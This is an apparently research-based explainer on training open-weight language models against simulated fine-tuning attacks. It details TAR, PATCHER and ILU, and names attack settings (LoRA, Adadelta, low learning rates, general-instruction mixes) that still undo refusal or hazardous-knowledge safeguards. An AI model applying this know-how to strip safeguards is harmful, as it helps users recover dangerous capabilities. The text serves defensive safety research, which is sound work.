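# Choosing the simulated attackers in tamper-resistance training

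## How a model is trained against simulated fine-tuning attacks

Tamper-resistance training prepares a language model for public release so that its safeguards survive retraining by others. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model much as a malicious user might later, and after each attack adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less. A safeguard here is any protective property that the developer trains into the model before release. The two most studied are refusal of harmful requests and lack of hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious.

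### Open weights and fine-tuning attacks

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and a fairly standard program that uses them to predict text. A company that keeps the weights private serves the model over the internet and can check what goes in and what comes out. When a developer releases the weights openly, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that access rules and filters on inputs and outputs are then useless, because the user controls the computer that would have to enforce them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's point that nobody can roll back all the existing copies of a public model. Any protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves, which the user can change.

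The usual way to change a model's weights is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. The program measures how badly the model predicts a batch of examples, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Each shift is one optimizer step. A fine-tuning attack removes safeguards with the same procedure developers use to install them. Ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers can be enough to make a model produce harmful responses, according to earlier work cited in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues write that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undo the techniques meant to resist such attacks.

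The common explanation for why attacks need so little fine-tuning, taken from Jain and colleagues (2023), is that fine-tuning rarely alters what a model can do. It adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact. A model that refuses to describe a poison can usually still describe it, so the attacker does not have to teach it any chemistry. The same seems to hold for many methods meant to delete knowledge. When Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attacked a model treated with one such method, LLMU, the supposedly deleted biology came back in under 20 steps, faster than anyone would expect a model to learn the subject from nothing. The explanation also fits results from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on text from which they had filtered dual-use biology. Those models had little knowledge to revive,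 and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which the defender first commits to one set of weights. The attacker then inspects them and picks the data, the training objective, the optimizer, the schedule and the number of steps. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still competent, so *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, the attack settings that made one model look most harmful also cut its accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%, which probably left it of little use to anyone.

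Tamirisa and colleagues also assume that the attacker has full access to the weights but limited computing power, for instance enough for 500 steps. They exclude anyone who could use a significant fraction of the computing power that the original training took, since that person could train a model without safeguards. They also exclude attacks that use cleverly worded prompts and leave the weights unchanged. Within these limits, the defender tries to increase the computing power needed to remove the safeguards, but can't make removal impossible.

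### Two safeguards and how researchers measure them

For refusal, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. The researcher sends the attacked model a fixed list of requests, and a judge, normally another model, decides whether each answer does what the request asked. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines ASR this way for prompt attacks, and work on fine-tuning attacks has adopted the definition. A lower ASR is better for the defender. Some studies instead report the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and also accounts for how specific and convincing the harmful answer is. Hossain and colleagues raised all 21 open-weight models they tested above 0.74 on this score while staying within their limit on how much ability a model could lose, including five models whose makers had added defenses.

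An attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight commonly used judges the same outputs from two models and obtained rates between 1.9% and 7.7%; a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Raising the pass mark on a five-point scale from 3 to 5 was alone enough to cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. All eight judges gave a much stronger attack a much higher rate, but the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A large fall in ASR within one study is therefore meaningful, but ASRs from studies with different judges are not really comparable.

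The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Tamirisa and colleagues use a version with 3,668 questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover information that leads to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help people who want to misuse it. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge for malicious use, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan.

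The key measure is post-attack accuracy, the model's WMDP score after a fine-tuning attack, where lower is better for the defender. A low score before the attack doesn't show that a safeguard will withstand it. For example, RMU trains a model to lose the knowledge in a forget set (text on the subject to be withheld) while keeping the knowledge in a retain set (text on everything else). Tamirisa and colleagues found that a Llama-3-8B model with this safeguard scored 31.2% on the biosecurity questions, close to guessing. After fine-tuning attacks, the model averaged 64.9%, against 70.5% for the same model with no safeguard.

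A model can score well above the 25% floor set by chance just by learning how multiple-choice questions tend to look. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so a post-attack accuracy of 40% does not by itself show that any virology knowledge has returned. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

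### The training loop

The idea of simulating the attack during training goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They trained a small language model to stay good at recognising a person's profession from text but be hard to adapt to recognising gender, their stand-in for a harmful use. They assumed an adversary who would search a set of adaptation procedures for the most effective one, and they aimed to make adaptation require so much data and computing that starting from scratch would look no worse. Simulating the adaptation was essential, since simpler adversarial losses hardly hindered it.

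Later methods differ in many details, but a typical round of training goes as follows.

1. Copy the current weights.
2. Draw one simulated attacker and run its attack on the copy, for a set number of optimizer steps. These steps are the inner loop.
3. Compute the tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy, preferably with data that the attacker did not train on. This loss is low if the safeguard still holds.
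4. Compute a second loss on the original, unattacked weights, which is low if the model has kept its general ability.
5. Update the original weights so as to lower both losses, and throw the copy away. This is one step of the outer loop.

The defender then repeats this process from the updated weights, typically for hundreds of rounds. Some methods sample several attackers before each update and average the results.

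Written as a formula, the defender looks for weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(a(\theta);D_{\mathrm{TR}})\big]\;+\;\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\;L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;D_{\mathrm{retain}}).$$

This is the objective of TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, in different notation. Here $\theta$ is the weights that the defender will release, and an attacker $a$ is a procedure that turns weights $\theta$ into attacked weights $a(\theta)$. The training attack distribution $P$ is the set of simulated attackers with the probability of drawing each one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. (Replacing the average with a maximum would prepare the model for its worst attacker.) $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, computed on the data $D_{\mathrm{TR}}$, and $L_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is the loss that protects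 general ability, computed on the retain set $D_{\mathrm{retain}}$. The fixed factors $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}$ set how much of one goal the defender will give up for the other.

The retain term is necessary because without it, the formula would not penalize a model with random weights, which resists tampering well but is useless.

In principle, updating $\theta$ requires the gradient of $L_{\mathrm{TR}}(a(\theta))$ with respect to $\theta$, which means differentiating through every step of the attack. Defenders usually approximate this with the gradient at the attacked weights. They treat the attack vector $a(\theta)-\theta$, which is the total change the attack makes to the weights, as a constant, and apply to $\theta$ the small change that would lower the loss at $a(\theta)$.

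$L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is a differentiable substitute for the defender's actual goal. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* describes that goal, for a refusal safeguard, as a low attack success rate (ASR) after an attack on data unknown to the defender, with the model's usefulness above some minimum. ASR is computed by counting judged answers, so it has no gradient, and the defender needs a smooth substitute such as the error in predicting safe responses. The substitute can also target a different outcome. Zloczower and colleagues group methods of this type as "look-ahead" defenses and note that some are designed to keep the attacked model refusing, while at least one is designed to make it collapse and become useless, so that the attacker gains nothing from breaking the safeguard.

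The objective rewards resistance only to the attackers that $P$ includes. Resistance to other attackers may appear anyway, because attacks resemble one another, but only testing can establish it. Zloczower and colleagues similarly criticize all fifteen defenses they surveyed for relying on a limited model of the attacker and having nothing to enforce the protection after release. They fine-tuned models carrying six of these defenses for up to 3,375 steps, and in all 72 runs the model ended more harmful than it began, though in one pairing of defense and model the harmfulness score stayed very low throughout. These results are discouraging, but they are weak evidence against simulating attacks in general, because only two of the six defenses simulate a fine-tuning attack, and both simulate a single step.

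### What defines a simulated attacker

In practice, a simulated attacker is a short list of settings. The same list describes a test attacker, which researchers run on the finished model to see whether the safeguard still works afterward.

| Setting | What it determines | Examples from published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The examples in the attack | Text on a hazardous subject; harmful requests with compliant answers; harmless text |
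| Loss | The error that the attack reduces | Error in predicting the next piece of text |
| Optimizer | The rule for turning gradients into weight changes | AdamW, Adadelta, gradient descent with momentum |
| Learning rate | The size of each change | 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Schedule | How the learning rate varies during the attack | Constant; gradual warmup; slow decay |
| Batch size | Examples per step | 8 to 128 |
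| Length | Number of optimizer steps | 64 to 10,000 |
| Weights changed | Which numbers the attack may alter | All of them, or a low-rank update |
| Random seed | Chance elements, such as the order of the examples | Any integer |

Full-parameter fine-tuning trains every weight, whereas low-rank (LoRA) fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices whose product is the weight update.

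The table includes the seed because it can change the results, even though no attacker would think of it as a strategy. Zloczower and colleagues note that Qi and colleagues repeated published attacks on two defenses, including TAR, and found that changes as small as a new seed or a different learning-rate schedule overturned the original conclusions.

The number of possible attackers grows quickly, even with only a few options for each setting. Four datasets, five learning rates, four optimizers, three training lengths and two choices of which weights to change give 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 480 different attackers. Adding three schedules and three batch sizes brings the total to 4,320, still with a single seed. This count omits learning rates between the five chosen values, as well as attacks that switch datasets halfway through.

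A real attacker can take their time searching this space and needs to succeed only once. Hossain and colleagues imitate such an attacker by trying 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack. The defender has to run a simulated attack each time the training loop draws one, which takes enough compute that training can include only a few kinds. TAR uses six for its biosecurity safeguard, and there are about 16 trillion ways to pick six attackers out of 480. Many of the 480 must be near-duplicates, so the defender's main hope is to find a handful that can stand in for most of the rest.

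## The attackers used in TAR, a worked specification

The six attackers that TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) uses for biosecurity are a useful example for judging how much a small set of attackers can cover, because Tamirisa and colleagues list the settings of every attacker used in training and testing. They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights. They trained three versions to lack hazardous knowledge, one each for biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a fourth to keep refusing harmful requests.

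Each version of TAR first applies an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't itself need to survive fine-tuning, and then trains the model against simulated attackers. For hazardous knowledge, the safeguard is Random Mapping, which trains the model to turn text on the hazardous subject into random internal signals while still predicting other text as usual.

### The training attackers

Every simulated attacker in TAR runs for 64 steps with the AdamW optimizer, takes 64 examples per step, uses no warmup and changes all the weights. The attackers differ only in their data and learning rate.

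| Safeguard | What the attacker trains on | Learning rates | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Biology text from the Pile | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| Biosecurity | Biology text from Camel AI | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| Biosecurity | Harmless text, then biology text from the Pile | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| Chemistry and cybersecurity, each | Text on the subject | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
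| Chemistry and cybersecurity, each | Harmless text | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| Chemistry and cybersecurity, each | Harmless text, then text on the subject | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| Refusal | Replies that human raters rejected | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 |

A separate language model picked out 7,558 passages on cellular biology from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The Camel AI dataset supplies 54,258 more. The harmless text combines other Pile passages with Magpie-Align, a set of instructions and answers. The refusal attackers train on the rejected replies in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which pairs each rejected reply with a preferred one.

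The attackers in TAR cover a narrow range. The two learning rates for hazardous knowledge differ only by a factor of two. The learning rates for the refusal attackers span a factor of twenty, but these attackers all train on the same dataset. Neither set includes a second optimizer, a second batch size or a low-rank attack.

### One update, step by step

For biosecurity, one step of the outer loop goes like this:

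1. Draw one of the six attackers, and one batch of biology text that no attacker trains on.
2. Start a fresh AdamW optimizer and run the attack for 64 steps.
3. After every fourth attack step, compute the tamper-resistance loss on the held-out batch and add its gradient to a running total. This gives 16 points along the run.
4. Go back to the original weights and compute the gradient of the retain loss there.
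5. Add the two gradients, with four times as much weight on tamper resistance, and update the original weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues give every fourth step as an example of the spacing, so the figure of 16 depends on that choice. If $\theta^{(4j)}$ is the weights after $4j$ attack steps and $x$ is the held-out batch, the combined gradient is

$$g=\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\cdot\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}\nabla L_{\mathrm{TR}}\big(\theta^{(4j)};x\big)+\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta),$$

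with $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}=4$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}=1$. The defender computes each gradient in the sum at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, which is the approximation described earlier.

Each attack needs a fresh optimizer because AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, which would otherwise carry over from the previous attack. The third step keeps a running total to save memory, since holding the calculations for all the points at once isn't feasible for a model of this size on reasonable hardware.

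For hazardous knowledge, the tamper-resistance loss is the negative entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next word fragment the same probability, so the defender tries to make the attacked model's predictions on biology text as uncertain as possible. Henderson and colleagues had earlier used the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a version of this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, and the attacker then recovered. With entropy, the defender eventually reached its goal at every step of the attack. For refusal, the tamper-resistance loss is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful reply.

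The biosecurity version went through 750 such updates, or 48,000 attack steps. If all six attackers were equally likely, each one ran about 125 times. The refusal version went through 100 updates and used a weight of 0.1 on the tamper-resistance loss instead of 4.

### Why 16 points are not 16 attackers

TAR uses 16 points from each simulated attack because attacks take a lot of compute. Ideally, the defender would average over many separate attacks before each update. But the weights after four steps of a 64-step attack are the same as those a four-step attack would have produced, and the same holds at every fourth step, so one run supplies the results of 16 attacks of increasing length. Running them separately would take 4 + 8 + … + 64 = 544 attack steps instead of 64. Tamirisa and colleagues took the idea from snapshot ensembles, a technique that saves several usable models from a single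 training run.

These attacks are not independent samples, as the TAR paper acknowledges. All 16 share one learning rate, one choice of data and the same first four batches. The attacks of 60 and 64 steps have 60 steps in common, so their gradients are probably very similar, and averaging them removes much less noise than averaging two unrelated attacks would. In practice, each update responds to one attacker at 16 stages of its run. If that is the Camel attacker with the higher learning rate, the update doesn't reflect the lower learning rate or the Pile text, so the six attackers balance one another only over many updates.

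Reusing the run also changes the attack length in the objective. The points are evenly spaced from step 4 to step 64 and count equally, so the average simulated attack is 34 steps long, although the paper lists each attacker as running for 64 steps. Including the short attacks is sensible, since a real attacker can stop whenever the model is most useful to them, but it means half of the tamper-resistance gradient comes from attacks of 32 steps or fewer.

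All 16 points use the same held-out batch, so any change in the loss along the run comes from the attack. With a new batch each time, the loss would also vary because some passages are harder to predict than others. The drawback is that each update reflects only one small sample of the text that the safeguard should cover.

### Keeping the defender's text away from the attacker

Before training, Tamirisa and colleagues split each collection of hazardous text. The simulated attackers train on 80% of the text, and the defender computes the tamper-resistance loss on the remaining 20%. For biosecurity, they split the Pile and Camel collections separately and then combine the matching parts, so when an attacker trains on Pile text, the loss can be computed partly on Camel text.

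Their reason for the split comes from Nichol and colleagues, who studied first-order meta-learning, the family of training methods to which TAR belongs. They found that performance fell when the outer loss used data that the inner loop had already seen. The split also suits the defender's purpose. An attacker who fine-tunes on some biology text hopes to recover the rest of the subject, but a loss on the attacker's own passages would mostly measure how well the model had memorised them. Memorisation is a real possibility because one 64-step run uses 4,096 examples, and the Pile attackers have only about 6,000 to draw on.

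A random split keeps passages apart, but the two parts still come from the same sources and have the same style. The defender can't use it to measure how well the safeguard resists an attacker who uses a different kind of text. To measure that, the defender has to test the finished model with data from other sources.

### How new the test attackers are

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished biosecurity model against 26 attackers, running each three times with different random seeds. Every attack lasted 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the longest attack simulated in training. Apart from length, most of the attackers closely resembled those used in training.

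| What differs from training, besides length | Post-attack accuracy at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Post-attack accuracy at 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (biology text from the Pile) | 25 | 25 |
| Harmless text only | 24 | 24 |
| Hazardous biology text unseen in training | 24 | 24 |
| Hazardous text first, then harmless text | 30 | 28 |
| Adadelta optimizer | 43 | 44 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW optimizer | 25 | 28 |
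| Gradient descent with Nesterov momentum | 24 | 25 |
| Warmup over 30 steps | 25 | 25 |
| Learning rate that decays and restarts | 53 | 52 |
| Batch size 32 | 25 | 28 |
| Batch size 128 | 26 | 24 |
| LoRA | 68 | 62 |

The table lists 24 of the attackers. The other two train on Pile text at 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lowest learning rate in the biosecurity training list. They brought accuracy to 60% without warmup and 61% with it.

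Two of the 26 differ from a training attacker in nothing but length, and 23 differ in one further respect. Only the attacker that combines the low learning rate with warmup differs in two. Most of the individual settings are also repeats:

- 24 attackers use one of the two training learning rates.
- 24 change all the weights.
- 22 use batches of 64.
- 21 use neither warmup nor restarts.
- 20 use AdamW.
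- 20 train only on the Pile biology text.

Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell why an attack works. The LoRA attacker brings accuracy back to 68%, while the same attack on all the weights leaves it at 25%, so LoRA is fairly clearly the cause. But this approach leaves combinations untested. No attacker in the list uses LoRA on unseen text or Adadelta with a low learning rate, and no learning rate exceeds 4 × 10⁻⁵. A real attacker who tries dozens of configurations would soon reach such combinations.

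The list of test attackers isn't an independent sample of attacks either. Tamirisa and colleagues settled on many of them early on and added others when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions of TAR. At least once they changed the training list in response, adding the attacker that starts on harmless text. This is a reasonable way to build a defense, but it means the final scores somewhat overstate how well TAR would resist attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

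### The averages, and what they hide

TAR resisted the test attackers much better overall than any earlier safeguard that left the model usable, but it reduced the model's general ability somewhat. The figures below are average accuracies after an attack, in percent, and random guessing would score 25.

| | Biosecurity | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
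| RMU | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| TAR | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

The undefended model starts from a different score in each of the three subjects, so it helps to compare safeguards by the share of its above-guessing score that they remove. TAR removes 78% in biosecurity, 91% in chemistry and 83% in cybersecurity, while RMU removes between 8% and 20%. Chemistry and cybersecurity had 24 test attackers each, because Tamirisa and colleagues could not find good enough unseen text for them. TAR's two best results therefore don't measure how well it resists an attacker with new data.

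Most of the gain comes from the simulated attackers. With Random Mapping alone, the biosecurity model averaged 61.6% after the attacks. With the simulated attackers but no Random Mapping, it averaged 35.5%, nearly the same as full TAR, although it scored 47.3% before any attack. Random Mapping, the first stage, lowers the unattacked model's score.

The biosecurity average of 35.2% falls between two groups of results. The model stayed between 24% and 30% against 18 of the 26 attackers, but ended between 43% and 68% against the other eight, with a mean of about 55%. The average therefore depends on how many attackers of each kind are on the list, and a list with ten LoRA attackers instead of two would have made TAR look far worse. The weakest result matters more to a defender. The better LoRA attack brought the model to 68%, nearly the undefended model's score of 70.5%. The two Adadelta results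 are harder to interpret, because always picking the longest answer would score about as well.

Scores near 25% are ambiguous too. The attacked model may still lack the knowledge, or the attack may have damaged it so badly that it can answer very little. The average attack lowered the score of the model trained without Random Mapping from 47.3% to 35.5%, which suggests that damage plays some part. Either outcome would suit the defender. Harmless fine-tuning at a low learning rate still works. Tamirisa and colleagues trained an earlier TAR model on economics text for 800 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and its accuracy on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2% while its biosecurity score stayed at 24.0%.

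The weak spots also vary by subject. The two attackers with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ were very effective in biosecurity but reached only 27% and 30% in chemistry and 25% and 26% in cybersecurity, even though no training attacker for either of those subjects used that learning rate. LoRA attacks were among the most effective in all three subjects. They reached between 32% and 38% in chemistry and cybersecurity, which is at most a little over half of the way from guessing to the undefended score.

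The refusal results are much weaker. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five attacks, each making ten passes through 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions, or roughly 170 to 340 steps. Afterwards, the TAR model fulfilled an average of 63.9% of harmful requests (the ASR), compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model. Before any attack, TAR's ASR was higher than Llama's, at 31.4% against 14.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues did not prioritize reducing TAR's pre-attack ASR, but most people who download a model never attack it, and for those users the safeguard had become weaker.

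The experiment can't show whether the single training dataset caused the refusal version's weaker results. All five test attackers used a different dataset, but this version also had far fewer updates, a different loss and a much smaller weight on tamper resistance. Its tests were easier in one respect, because all five attackers used AdamW and changed every model weight, and none used LoRA, the most successful attack in the biosecurity tests.

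Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that robustness varied against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the training range, which they take as a sign that TAR is sensitive to which attackers the defender samples. In an earlier version of the paper, they said more bluntly that the method was not robust to LoRA. Neither passage mentions attacks using Adadelta, which were moderately successful at the learning rates used in training. Tamirisa and colleagues suspected that later work could easily fix such weaknesses, because adding the attacker that starts on harmless text had already fixed one. They could make that fix only because they had found the successful attack before releasing the model.

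## Which data the simulated attacker trains on

The attacker that Tamirisa and colleagues added to fix TAR differed from the others only in its data. Data matter this much because they largely determine the direction in which an attack moves the weights. With plain gradient descent, the attack vector after $T$ steps is

$$a(\theta)-\theta=-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla L_{\mathrm{attack}}(\theta_{t-1};B_t),$$

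where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B_t$ is the batch of examples at step $t$, and $\theta_{t-1}$ is the weights just before that step. The learning rate and the number of steps mostly determine how far the weights travel, and the batches determine where they go. AdamW rescales the gradients, but the direction still depends on the data. The model therefore gets practice only in the directions that the simulated data produce.

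Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured some of these directions in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*. They removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B with an unlearning method called NPO, then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task. They compared the two changes in the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was −0.41. In a model with seven billion weights, two unrelated directions would almost certainly score close to zero, so the harmless fine-tuning was partly reversing the unlearning.

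A defender has to choose where the harmful examples come from, what harmless data to combine with them, what order to put the two in, and how to shuffle the examples.

### The source of the harmful examples

PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, provides the most direct evidence on whether resistance carries over from one harmful dataset to another. It trains a model to keep refusing after simulated attacks of 300 steps, and the simulated attackers all train on harmful requests with unsafe answers from a single dataset, BeaverTails.

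Resistance carries over between samples from a single dataset, BeaverTails. Each simulated attack used a fresh random sample, and the attacks still did less and less damage to the model's safe answers as training went on.

The harmful examples in the test attacks came from unused parts of BeaverTails or from two other datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Toxic-DPO. By default, each attack trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The attacked model then answered harmful requests from three benchmarks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, followed in brackets by the ASR for a model with plain safety training and no simulated attacks.

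| Harmful data in the test attack | AdvBench requests | BeaverTails requests | HEx-PHI requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 18.2 (56.0) | 18.1 (38.8) | 26.5 (58.6) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 37.1 (70.4) | 18.8 (29.8) | 47.8 (66.6) |
| Toxic-DPO | 71.4 (76.1) | 15.7 (25.2) | 57.3 (71.1) |

On AdvBench requests, the simulated attacks cut the attack success rate by about two thirds when the test attacker also trained on BeaverTails, by just under half with PKU-SafeRLHF, and by 6% with Toxic-DPO. The 6% reduction is smaller than the spread between repeated runs of the plainly trained model, so it is hardly evidence of protection.

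By contrast, PATCHER's ASR on the BeaverTails requests stays between 15.7% and 18.8% whichever dataset the attacker uses. The safe answers in the defender's training data also derive from BeaverTails, so the model was trained most on refusing this kind of request. A new attack dataset seems to do the most damage when the requests also differ from those in the defender's training data. The experiment used one source for both the simulated attacks and the safe answers, so it can't show which of them a defender should diversify first.

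TAR's biosecurity model was more resistant to data from a new source. Its accuracy was only 24% after fine-tuning on hazardous biology text that was absent from its training. TAR's simulated attackers had trained on two collections of biology text instead of one, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to attribute the better result to the second collection.

The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on the judge. With Qwen3-Max as judge, the simulated attacks cut the average ASR across the three benchmarks after a BeaverTails attack from 51.1% to 20.9%, a 59% reduction. With four other models as judges, the reduction was only between 22% and 27%. PATCHER's developers did not repeat this check for the other two attack datasets, so the order of the rows on AdvBench is probably more reliable than the exact gaps between them.

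PATCHER also protects less well against attackers with more data. It cut the attack success rate on AdvBench by 42.9% on average over several dataset sizes, but did best when the attack dataset was small. Its developers suspect that attacks using small datasets all follow similar paths, which the simulated attacks cover, while larger datasets produce noisier, more varied paths. A simpler possible explanation is that, if the harmful share stays the same, a larger dataset contains more distinct harmful examples and is therefore a stronger attack on any model.

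### Harmless data in the mix

Harmless data is useful to an attacker because it helps keep the model competent and can undo a safeguard by itself. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Zephyr model safeguarded with RMU on six harmless tasks, including solving mathematics problems, sorting news articles by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive. The model scored 32% on the WMDP biosecurity questions before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, its score on those questions averaged 58% or 59%, whichever task it was trained on, compared with about 63% for a model with no safeguard.

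For refusal, PATCHER varied the share of harmful examples in the test attack's training data. Training against simulated attacks reduced the attack success rate on AdvBench by 59% on average across these shares, with the clearest benefit when 5% to 50% of the examples were harmful. The simulated attackers trained only on harmful examples, so the model's resistance carried over to attacks that also used harmless ones.

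The kind of harmless data made more difference. The table below gives ASR averaged over the three benchmarks, with BeaverTails as the harmful data throughout. Alpaca is a set of general instructions with answers, and Code-Alpaca is a similar set about programming.

| Test attack | PATCHER | Plain safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples mixed with GSM8K | 20.9 | 51.1 |
| Harmful examples mixed with Code-Alpaca | 36.2 | 48.7 |
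| Harmful examples mixed with Alpaca | 42.8 | 48.8 |
| GSM8K first, then harmful examples | 30.8 | 44.5 |
| Harmful examples first, then GSM8K | 21.9 | 30.2 |

Replacing the mathematics with general instructions doubled PATCHER's ASR and removed most of its advantage, while the plainly trained model's ASR hardly changed. The first row is an average of five runs and the other rows have no reported spread, but the increase of 22 percentage points is much larger than PATCHER's variation between seeds in the main experiments.

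*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* argues that general instructions resemble harmful requests more closely than mathematics problems do, so training on them interferes more with refusal. This is plausible, since general-instruction data and harmful data both teach the model to do what the user asks. A defender could add general instructions to the simulated attacks, though PATCHER's developers did not try this. Someone who tests a refusal safeguard only with mathematics mixed into the attack data will probably overestimate how well the safeguard works.

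The defender also has to check that the supposedly harmless data contain nothing hazardous. After the first release of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found that Magpie-Align, the instruction dataset they had used to preserve general ability, contained a significant amount of the hazardous material they were trying to remove. This contamination left the model vulnerable to certain prompts. Cleaning the data and retraining removed the weakness.

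Contamination can also hurt honest users of the finished model. When TAR keeps hazardous knowledge out of an attacked model, the attack also leaves the model with poor general ability. A biology teacher who fine-tunes a TAR-trained model on coursework that includes some of the withheld material could end up with a bad model without knowing why.

### One harmless dataset or several

Wang and colleagues tested a method called invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) and found that using one harmless dataset prepared models for unknown fine-tuning at least as well as using three.

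ILU doesn't simulate an attack. It adds a penalty to an ordinary unlearning loss $L_{\mathrm{unlearn}}$, so that the defender minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{unlearn}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}\,L(w\circ\theta;D)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2.$$

Here $D$ is a fine-tuning dataset that the defender picks, $L$ is the loss on it, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $w$ is a dummy factor that scales the model's output. The penalty is small when changing $w$ slightly would barely change the loss. In that one respect, the model resembles one that has finished training on $D$, so further training on $D$ should change it less. With several datasets, the defender adds one penalty for each.

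The versions below use GSM8K, either alone or with AGNews (news topics) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The figures are WMDP accuracies in percent, averaged over three points during fine-tuning and over the six harmless tasks.

| Unlearning method | No penalty | Penalty on one dataset | Penalty on three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58 | 35 | 36 |
| NPO | 53 | 44 | 48 |

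Including a dataset in the penalty did not make the model more resistant to fine-tuning on it either. With RMU, the version trained only on GSM8K resisted fine-tuning on AGNews and WinoGrande better than the version whose penalty had included them (33% versus 37% for AGNews, and 33% versus 38% for WinoGrande). With NPO, using three datasets also lowered general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 51.7% with three datasets, 55.5% with one, and 56.7% without the penalty.

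Wang and colleagues suggest that using several datasets makes the optimization harder, because the unlearning has to avoid conflict with several fine-tuning directions at once. Their setup also puts the three-dataset version at a disadvantage, since each of its datasets supplied only 16 examples per step, while the single dataset supplied 48. Keeping the total the same makes the test fair for a defender who can use only a fixed number of examples per step, but it doesn't show what would happen if each of the three datasets supplied 48.

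The measured directions help explain why one dataset can be enough. In an NPO model trained with the GSM8K penalty, the similarity between the directions of later fine-tuning and the original unlearning was 0.09 instead of −0.41. The two were nearly at right angles, so fine-tuning could change the model without undoing much of the unlearning.

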